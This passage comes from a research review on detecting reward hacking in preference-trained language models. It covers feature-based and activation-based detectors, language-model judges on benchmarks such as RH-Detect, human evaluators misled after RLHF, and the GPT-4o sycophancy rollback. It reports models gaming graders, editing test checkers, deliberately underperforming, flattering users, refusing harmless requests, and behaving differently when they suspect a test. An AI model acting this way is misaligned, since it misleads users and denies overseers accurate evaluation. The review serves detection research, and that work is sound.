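Here fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is how much it adds to the score per unit of activity. The researchers then take 100 to 500 examples of a known kind of hacking and compare each feature's average contribution there with its contribution in general:

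hacking index = (average on hacked examples − general average) / general standard deviation

They flag a feature if it raises the reward on the hacked examples and its index is above 2. Suppose one feature responds to relevant detail and adds 1.2 points on hacked examples, against 1.1 in general with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its index is 0.25. Suppose another responds to refusal phrases and adds 0.9 points on hacked examples, against 0.1 in general with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its index is 2.7. They would flag only the refusal feature because, although it adds fewer points on hacked examples than the other feature, it adds unusually many there compared with what it adds in general.

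This rule works best for features that are rare in ordinary responses. If a feature contributes the same amount whenever it appears, and appears in a share p of ordinary responses, its index can't exceed √((1 − p)/p), even when every hacked example has it. That limit is 2 when p is 20%. A feature found in 1% of ordinary responses needs to appear in only about 21% of hacked ones to pass the threshold, but one found in 30% can never pass it by becoming more common. Lists and bold text could be such common features, and a policy can exploit them because they are already common.

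The features that Beigi and colleagues flagged look like plausible hacks. For responses that exploited length, they found 22 features, which GPT-4o described as elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For excessive caution, they found 19, which it described as refusal templates, hedging and appeals to safety. But GPT-4o wrote these descriptions from text in the hacked examples, so it is not very surprising that it found refusal phrases in a set of needless refusals.

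### How accurately IR³ detects hacks

To score a response, the researchers add up the contributions of the flagged features and take the size of the total. They compared this score with the proxy reward and with a simple heuristic for each kind of hacking, such as length:

| Kind of hacking | Proxy reward, AUROC | Heuristic, AUROC | IR³, AUROC | IR³, AUPRC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, with a gold reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
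| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly a detector's average precision as its cut-off is loosened until it catches every hack instead of only a few.

In the abstract, the researchers report precision above 90% for identifying hacking features. In the introduction, they give the same figure for detecting hacked outputs, which is a different claim. They provide no table of results for either. Precision on outputs could exceed 90% at a strict cut-off, but not at every cut-off, because average precision is only 0.78 to 0.84. The AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 are better supported.

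Even those depend on labels whose origin is unclear. Beigi and colleagues define a hacked example as a response with a high proxy reward and misaligned behaviour, but don't explain who decided which responses qualified. In the simulated case, the labels could have come from a gold reward. For excessive caution, a person or a model had to judge whether each refusal was justified.

The baselines are also weak. Neither the proxy reward nor a length count uses the hacked examples, whereas IR³ uses them to choose its features. Comparing IR³ with a simple classifier trained on the same few hundred examples would show how much the reward reconstruction adds. IR³'s lead was only 0.09 on length, the one case where the heuristic suited the hack.

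The researchers found stronger evidence that the flagged features matter by training the policy further on the reconstructed reward, with a penalty on those features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. A KL penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests only to 18.2% and lowered refusals of harmful requests to 88.2%. Weakening the training in general would be unlikely to produce such a selective change.

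### Other detectors that use sparse features

The sparse features a method finds depend on which examples it compares. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features in a reward model whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses, and has GPT-4o rate how relevant each one is to safety. This requires no hacking labels, but it finds features the reward model uses to predict preferences, which may be legitimate. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) instead compares hacked with normal reasoning steps, then corrects the reward model's scores for the features that differ. These features are more specific to hacking, but finding them requires steps already labelled as hacked or normal.

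Sparse features of the policy can provide a warning of reward hacking before a response is complete. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart, token by token, and averaged its outputs over the response. They tested it on new copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of example.

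When 5% of the training data was hacking examples, the classifier's F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements was 0.91 for Falcon3-7B, 0.90 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier had never seen activations from those copies, so this is a useful kind of transfer. But its training labels recorded which copy wrote a response, so it may partly detect the effects of fine-tuning on that dataset. The policies had also learned to hack by imitation, and a policy that discovers a hack through reinforcement learning may have different activations.

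A hacking signal learned from code may transfer to ordinary language more easily for changing behaviour than for detecting hacks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) derived a "hacking" direction in a model's activations from a small set of labelled coding transcripts. Steering the model away from that direction also reduced hacking in natural-language tasks. They didn't measure how accurately the direction would detect hacks in those tasks, and the ARA results show that a signal can reduce hacking on a new task while detecting it barely better than chance.

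### What each method needs

| Method | Reward model | Policy | Hacking examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARA's auditor | Scores and activations | A starting model to train the generator | Generated automatically |
| IR³ | None | Responses from before and after training | 100 to 500 labelled responses |
| Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor | None | Activations during generation | A fine-tuning set of hacks |

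A developer running RLHF has access to everything listed in the table, so it could use any of these methods. ARA suits the developer best, because the developer can train it before the policy and then use it to score each response during policy training. IR³ needs a trained policy to compare with the earlier one, so it finds hacking only after the developer has paid for the training run.

IR³ is the only one of the three methods that an outside auditor could use with just text and someone to label the hacks. But the text must include responses from before preference training, which can be hard to get. Companies that release a model often release the base model too, but these responses should come from the reference model, which has already been through supervised fine-tuning. If an auditor uses the base model instead, the reconstructed reward will also include what the policy learned by imitating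 good answers, such as replying to questions. Labelled hacks might still single out the suspicious features, but the auditor could no longer tell from the reward which of them came from preference training.

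## Language models as detectors, compared across datasets

The simplest detector is a language model that reads a transcript and classifies it as reward hacking or not. It needs no activations or training, but measuring its accuracy requires labelled transcripts. The public datasets that contain them differ in format, in who chose the labels and in what counts as a hack. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven such datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows and sorts the behaviour into six categories: gaming style (such as padding), sycophancy, gaming an evaluation (such as hardcoding test answers), interfering with the test environment, tampering with the code that computes the reward, and deception.

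Most of the rows are multiple-choice questions. The main test used 5,021 free-text responses from the six sources the team had at the start.

### Where the labels come from

School of Reward Hacks, the largest of the six datasets, has short writing and coding tasks whose prompts state how the answer will be scored. One prompt asks for a recommendation letter and mentions that positive words raise the score, and the hacked answer is full of superlatives. A dataset by the Alignment Forum writer Jozdien has hacked code and hacked answers to literary questions. The Matonski dataset has 50 computing problems with grading code that shows where the expected answers are stored. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle and lets them edit the file that checks the solution.

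The other two sources contain long records of AI agents using tools. TRACE comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). MALT comes from *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents.

| Source | Responses | Written by | Did someone prompt the hacks? | Label check |
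|---|---:|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | GPT-4o | Yes | Language model |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | None |
| TRACE | 517 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | People |
| MALT | 419 | Various models | Some | People |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | o4-mini | No | Fixed rule |
| Matonski | 100 | GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | Language model |

If hacked and clean responses came from different tasks, a detector could do well by recognising the task. School of Reward Hacks and Matonski mostly avoid this problem by including a hacked and a clean answer to the same prompt. For MALT, Quan and colleagues looked for a clean run by the same model on the same task, then one from the same family of tasks, and otherwise used any clean run that a person had reviewed. Jozdien and TRACE have their own unpaired clean examples, and for Countdown-Code they sampled equal numbers of hacked and honest transcripts.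 They acknowledge that a detector could still use differences in style to classify the unpaired examples.

Quan and colleagues kept the original labels or derived new ones by rule. They count a Countdown-Code transcript as hacked if the model's version of the test file no longer contains a particular check. This rule suits o4-mini, which Khalifa and colleagues found altering the checker. But a small Qwen model in the same study cheated only by changing the puzzle's target number, not the test file, so the rule would label all of its hacks clean.

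The MALT labels are a bigger problem. Judging by the benchmark's category counts, 407 of the 419 MALT responses fall under deception, which here covers runs labelled as sabotage and the clean runs matched with them. METR produced most of the sabotage runs by instructing a model to underperform. Failing on purpose is nearly the opposite of raising a score, so these runs aren't reward hacking in the usual sense. METR also found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, but very few of them can be among the 419.

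### Six models with one prompt

Each detector received the transcript and a short definition of reward hacking and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the user would want to flag the response. Quan and colleagues used a cut-off of 50 for every model.

| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per source | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
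| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

The best results are impressive for such small, cheap models. The false-positive rates matter most for monitoring. The figures imply that Qwen caught about 90% of the hacks and GPT-5 Nano about 85%, but if only 5% of responses were hacks, about 57% of Qwen's flags would be correct, compared with 11% of GPT-5 Nano's.

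GPT-5 Nano gives high scores to many clean responses, so a different threshold would help it. Wong and colleagues set a separate threshold for each judge in each environment because judges use different parts of the scale. But changing the threshold would not fix GPT-5 Nano's ranking of the responses, and its AUROC was the lowest by either measure.

Whether the detector sees the policy's reasoning also affects the result. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a subset of 800 responses, but raised the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.779 to 0.849 on nearly the full set. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 0.97 to 0.92 for a judge of terminal agents. METR found that seeing the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because the hack is visible in the code.

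### How a pooled score can flatter a detector

Suppose a detector can't tell hacks from clean responses but can recognise which dataset a response came from. Dataset A has 90 hacks and 10 clean responses, and the detector scores them all 0.8. Dataset B has 10 hacks and 90 clean responses, and the detector scores them all 0.2. Its AUROC within each dataset is 0.5. Pooling the two datasets gives 10,000 pairings of a hack with a clean response. The detector orders 8,100 of these correctly, ties on 1,800 and gets 100 wrong, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90.

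RH-Detect mostly avoids this extreme case because hacks make up about half of every source, but only about 29% of its possible pairings match a hack with a clean response from the same source. The other pairings partly measure whether a detector uses its scale consistently across very different tasks. GPT-5 Nano seems to do this badly, since its pooled AUROC is lower than its average AUROC per source.

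Pooling also gives large sources more weight. School of Reward Hacks and Jozdien supply 73% of the responses, and the two tool-use sources only 19%. When each source is weighted equally, the tool-use sources count for a third of the average, and Qwen 3.5 Flash's score falls from 0.962 to 0.943. An average can still hide a very low score on one source, so a developer also needs the individual scores.

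### The gap on tool use

The four strongest detectors with results on all six sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two tool-use sources, MALT and TRACE, than on the other four. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 96.1% to 80.2%. Most of the extra errors were missed hacks, with recall 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE.

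Quan and colleagues present this as a weakness in monitoring agents, while noting that length, task, format and type of hack all change along with tool use. In their category figures, these four detectors were 90% to 92% accurate on deception, which is nearly all MALT. To produce the combined results, they must have been only about 65% to 76% accurate on TRACE. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from TRACE, and tool use alone doesn't explain it.

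To make TRACE hard, Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write conversations in which the hack emerges gradually and takes careful thought to notice, along with clean conversations that look suspicious at first. By contrast, METR warns that the prompted examples in its MALT dataset are often obvious. METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking on the 2,690 MALT runs that people had reviewed.

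On TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues' best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one conversation at a time and 63% when it compared ten. These scores are F1 averaged over the hacked and clean classes, though Deshpande and colleagues call them detection rates. Detectors also did better when more of the conversations in a group were clean. These results fit the success of CHERRL's log-reading agent, which could compare responses from across a whole training run.

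Detectors often treated a user's acceptance of a hacked solution as evidence that nothing was wrong. A flattering policy produces satisfied users, so a detector that makes this error would tend to miss the flattery.

### Training on some sources and testing on another

Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer yes or no. They trained it on five sources and tested it on the sixth, holding out each source in turn. A random split would have let the detector learn a dataset's templates and recognise them in the test.

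| Source left out of training | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

The average gain comes entirely from the Jozdien source, since the average change across the other five is slightly negative. The fine-tuned detector also became much more confident in some of its wrong answers.

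The drop on School of Reward Hacks may occur because it pairs hacked and clean answers to the same prompt. In most of the other training data, the hacked and clean responses answer different prompts, so a detector can learn differences in task or style that don't exist within these pairs. School of Reward Hacks is also the largest source, so leaving it out left the least training data. A version of the detector trained by reinforcement learning to give a probability avoided the drop, but its gain of 0.018 was not statistically significant.

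Training did not transfer between response formats at all:

| Training | AUROC on free text | AUROC on multiple choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free text | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

The detector that scored 0.997 was trained on data from all six free-text sources, though not on the test prompts. That score alone would make detecting reward hacks look nearly solved.

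### Padding and flattery

Padding and flattery are the benchmark's most relevant behaviours for a policy trained on human preferences. The style category has 2,261 free-text responses, and the four strongest detectors with full coverage classified 91% to 95% of them correctly. But many of these responses come from School of Reward Hacks, where the prompt includes the scoring rule, which is a strong hint about what to look for. In RLHF, the prompt doesn't specify what the reward model scores highly. A detector has to determine from the text whether a long answer is padded or thorough, and it may share the reward model's bias towards long answers.

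Flattery appears only in the multiple-choice questions, which Quan and colleagues did not give to the six off-the-shelf detectors. Some of these questions come from *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum. In one of its tasks, a person asks about an event they didn't see, and the answer that matches their belief earns the reward. Its researchers kept the tasks simple partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not understand more sophisticated ones. Recognising such an answer is very different from noticing that a written reply overpraises a weak essay. The poor transfer between formats gives little reason to expect a detector good at one to be good at the other.

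Nearly everything else in the free-text test is code or tool use. At least 85% of the responses come from sources whose creators prompted a model to produce the hacks, and none has a score from a reward model trained on human preferences. The results show that cheap language models can recognise many kinds of cheating when the transcript makes the task and the shortcut clear, but are weak evidence about whether they can recognise the subtler behaviours a policy learns from a preference-trained reward model.

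### Newer benchmarks

No public benchmark yet appears to test detectors on human-labelled hacks from preference-trained dialogue models. New detection datasets mostly cover agents. Terminal Wrench, which Quan and colleagues added after their experiments, has 3,632 hacked runs and 2,352 legitimate ones, all from terminal tasks. RewardHackBench, from the agent-testing framework Harbor, has 1,000 terminal runs, of which 154 are clean. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks.

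*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared language-model judges with human review on coding problems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on problems with clear specifications. However, the data contained only 12 hacks, and people mainly reviewed submissions that an automated check had flagged, so a hack that every check missed would probably be counted as clean. On problems where the tests rejected valid answers, even the best judges made several errors, and the right label was often debatable. Labels for dialogue would probably be disputed more often, because there are no tests to settle them.

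Work on dialogue mostly uses language models to measure hacking without testing how well the models detect it. *FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy over several conversation turns and reports rates from 27.4% for GPT-6-Astra to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash under an ordinary prompt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training. On one of its benchmarks, the same judges also score replies written by people, which helps separate excessive flattery from ordinary politeness.

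Two other studies looked at policies after training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o scored batches of responses for strange text and repeated templates. The smallest Qwen policy began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", though many of those responses were truthful. Like the identical opening lines in Raychev and colleagues' stories, this pattern is visible only across many responses. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes policies that learned to earn reward from a small Qwen judge with long, repetitive replies. The same tactic worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger model may detect hacks that a weaker one rewards.

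The closest thing to the missing benchmark is a set of responses from preference-trained policies that Miao and colleagues labelled using GPT-4. Testing another language model on this set would mostly measure whether it agrees with GPT-4. To measure how well a language model detects padding or flattery in a policy's replies, a developer would first need people to label some of those replies.

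## Human evaluators and deployed chatbots

Researchers usually rely on human evaluators when they doubt a judge or a detector. But a reward model learns from people's choices, so a policy that learns to exploit it may also learn to fool evaluators into approving the responses they are supposed to catch.

### Higher approval, same correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a policy built from Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, a policy built from DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average).

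For the reading task, the team trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (0.63).

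The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning. Each task used 250 questions.

| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
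|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before / after | 40.8% / 48.2% | 42.9% / 58.5% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before / after | 46.7% / 70.2% | 41.0% / 65.1% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last row gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues call this the false-positive rate because their evaluators were looking for correct outputs, but when the goal is to detect wrong outputs, it is the miss rate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' recall for wrong outputs fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall accuracy fell below that of a coin toss. In programming, recall fell from 70% to 52%.

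The evaluators got worse despite putting in at least as much effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests. The decline was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more errors, depending on the experiment. When the team instead rewarded policies for actual correctness, evaluators' approval and their acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

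Before reinforcement learning, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

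Other researchers had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that deliberately writes flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt, and a classifier reading its activations had reached an AUROC of 0.993. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar classifier on their own policies, it did little better than guessing. Success on planted misbehaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will catch misbehaviour that a policy learns from an imperfect reward.

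### The missing passages

The main objection is that the reading experiment gave the policy little chance of answering correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could not check answers against it. The policy could therefore gain reward mainly by sounding convincing.

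Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, a newer Llama model, full passages for both models and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy was again close to chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose.

They describe this last result as the disappearance of reward hacking, which is true only if hacking requires a fall in accuracy. A policy that gains proxy reward while still guessing is hacking in the broader sense. The result also weakens their claim that missing text fully explains the original fall in accuracy, because the fall disappeared while the text was still missing.

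Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. This is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that can't see the passage, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the policy, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

This criticism applies less to the programming experiment. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but most problems were intact. However, the reward came from a fixed rule about tests, so this experiment is less similar to training on human preferences than the other one, even though it is more convincing.

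Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the finding that these outputs misled people still stands. It remains uncertain how often ordinary preference training produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### What people reward

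People may be unreliable evaluators even when nobody has trained a model to fool them. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. Asking annotators to confirm their earlier choices may therefore catch few mistakes. Wu also tested fifteen language models, which noticed swaps mainly by matching text. When Wu removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, the share of swaps they missed rose from almost none to over half.

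In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. However, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that responses seemed warmest when they were supportive but balanced, and usually less warm once they became openly flattering. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), one participant compared an assistant that always agreed to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A policy trained on ratings might therefore learn moderate flattery, which is harder to notice.

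Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared users' ratings with a test of accuracy. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, instructing one to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and giving the fourth no such instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly disputed each version's answers to factual questions, 81.9% of the objective version's answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the fourth version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

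In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. Users of the objective version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for users of the version without instructions. Ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the version without instructions and either sycophantic version. User ratings thus did not distinguish an assistant that kept about 60% of its answers correct under pressure from one that kept fewer than 9%.

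The study shows that a satisfaction survey can be a poor test for sycophancy, but it doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The discussions covered questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, so participants had little chance to notice factual errors. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, and people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed modest differences.

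Style also affects public votes. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, added emotional tone and emoji to the features it corrects for when ranking models. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. The correction gives no credit for a friendly tone, which some voters may value, so a drop in rank doesn't prove reward hacking.

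In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that removing very few votes can change the top of a leaderboard, so a small advantage in style could decide which model comes first. Rankings based on MT-Bench's more carefully collected votes were more robust than those from Chatbot Arena.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

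OpenAI relied on users' approval when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

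OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

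Before the release, the new version generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the launch tests measured it.

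OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and happy users against a few experts' unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the added reward taught the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings through flattery, the higher ratings would have counted as an improvement in the test. Using a second judge that shares the first judge's bias creates the same problem.

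#### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI knew what it had changed, how the tests had turned out and that the released model was more sycophantic, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. In what it calls an early assessment, the company says it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

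The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, but neither account describes doing this. Without that test, the ratings have not been established as the cause. They are a plausible cause, partly because researchers had already found that annotators favored agreement.

The same missing evidence is needed to determine whether this was reward hacking. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a way of exploiting quirks in human evaluators without improving the responses, which fits this case well. OpenAI doesn't use the term "reward hacking" in its accounts, and they don't show whether the flattering responses earned higher rewards than better alternatives would have.

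The case also differs from standard RLHF, in which hired annotators usually compare two responses under written instructions. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a reply to their own question, often about their own ideas or problems. Users may therefore have a stronger reason than annotators to reward agreement, so the incident is weaker evidence about reward models trained on annotators' choices.

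The ChatGPT incident is good evidence that this kind of failure can pass ordinary tests and reach the public. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. But the accounts omit how often the model flattered people, how many users took part in the A/B test, and by how much they preferred the new version.

The case also can't show how reliably expert testers detect reward hacking. The testers' unease was justified this time, but their false-positive rate depends on how often they feel the same way about updates that turn out to be fine. Researchers can't use the case to compare automated detectors either, because OpenAI published neither the reward scores nor a labelled set of responses.

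#### The new checks

In the second account, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In the first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback. Its later system card for GPT-5, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists less sycophancy among the model's advances.

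### Measuring sycophancy in use

Tests built from difficult cases can show whether a new model is better than the last one, but not how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this warning about several of its own safety tests. To estimate that rate, a developer has to sample real conversations.

Anthropic looked for sycophancy in 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It selected those in which people asked for personal guidance and used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. According to a passage from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about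 relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

The accuracy of these rates depends on the classifier. Suppose it catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 5.3% of conversations are sycophantic, it will flag about 4.2% of all conversations correctly and 4.7% wrongly, for a total of about 9%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of clean conversations would flag the same total even if none were sycophantic.

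Comparing two models with the same classifier is somewhat safer, provided the classifier's errors are similar for both. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included new data on relationship guidance, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in that area and a lower rate in other areas. But new versions usually differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new data.

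Reducing flattery can make a model worse in other ways. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that measured only flattery would miss the second change. Sonnet 5 also said more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. If it flatters less when a conversation looks like a test, its results will understate how much it flatters real users.

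## What a small labelled sample can establish

Claims about a detector's accuracy usually rest on a few hundred human-labelled responses, often with far fewer hacks among them. A sample of that size can show that a detector is much better than guessing, but usually not how many hacks it misses or how many of its flags would be right in an ordinary training run.

### The 200-case check

In the energy-loss study by Miao and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled the hacked dialogue responses and InfoRM labelled the hacked summaries. To check these labels, the researchers had two experts judge a random sample of 200 dialogue cases and 200 summaries. The experts agreed with GPT-4 on 195 of the dialogue cases (97.5%) and with InfoRM on 190 of the summaries (95%).

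Another 200 cases would have given slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a proportion p among n cases, a method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The interval is 94.3% to 98.9% for GPT-4 and 91.0% to 97.3% for InfoRM. The two labellers differ by 2.5 points, give or take 3.7, so the check doesn't show that either is more reliable.

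Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which fails on small samples. If a detector gets 20 cases out of 20 right, the simple formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while Wilson's gives 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the simple formula's intervals are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks.

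A bigger problem with the 200-case check is that agreement lumps together missed hacks and false alarms. Miao and colleagues report the agreement rates but not how many of the cases were hacks. Suppose 20 of the 200 dialogue cases were. GPT-4's five errors could all be missed hacks, for a recall of 75%, or all false alarms, for a precision of 80%. A labeller that never flagged anything would agree with the experts 90% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of hacks, with 95% intervals in brackets:

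| Hacks among the 200 | Recall if all five errors are misses | Precision if all five are false alarms | Agreement from never flagging |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% (24–76%) | 67% (42–85%) | 95% |
| 20 | 75% (53–89%) | 80% (61–91%) | 90% |
| 100 | 95% (89–98%) | 95% (89–98%) | 50% |

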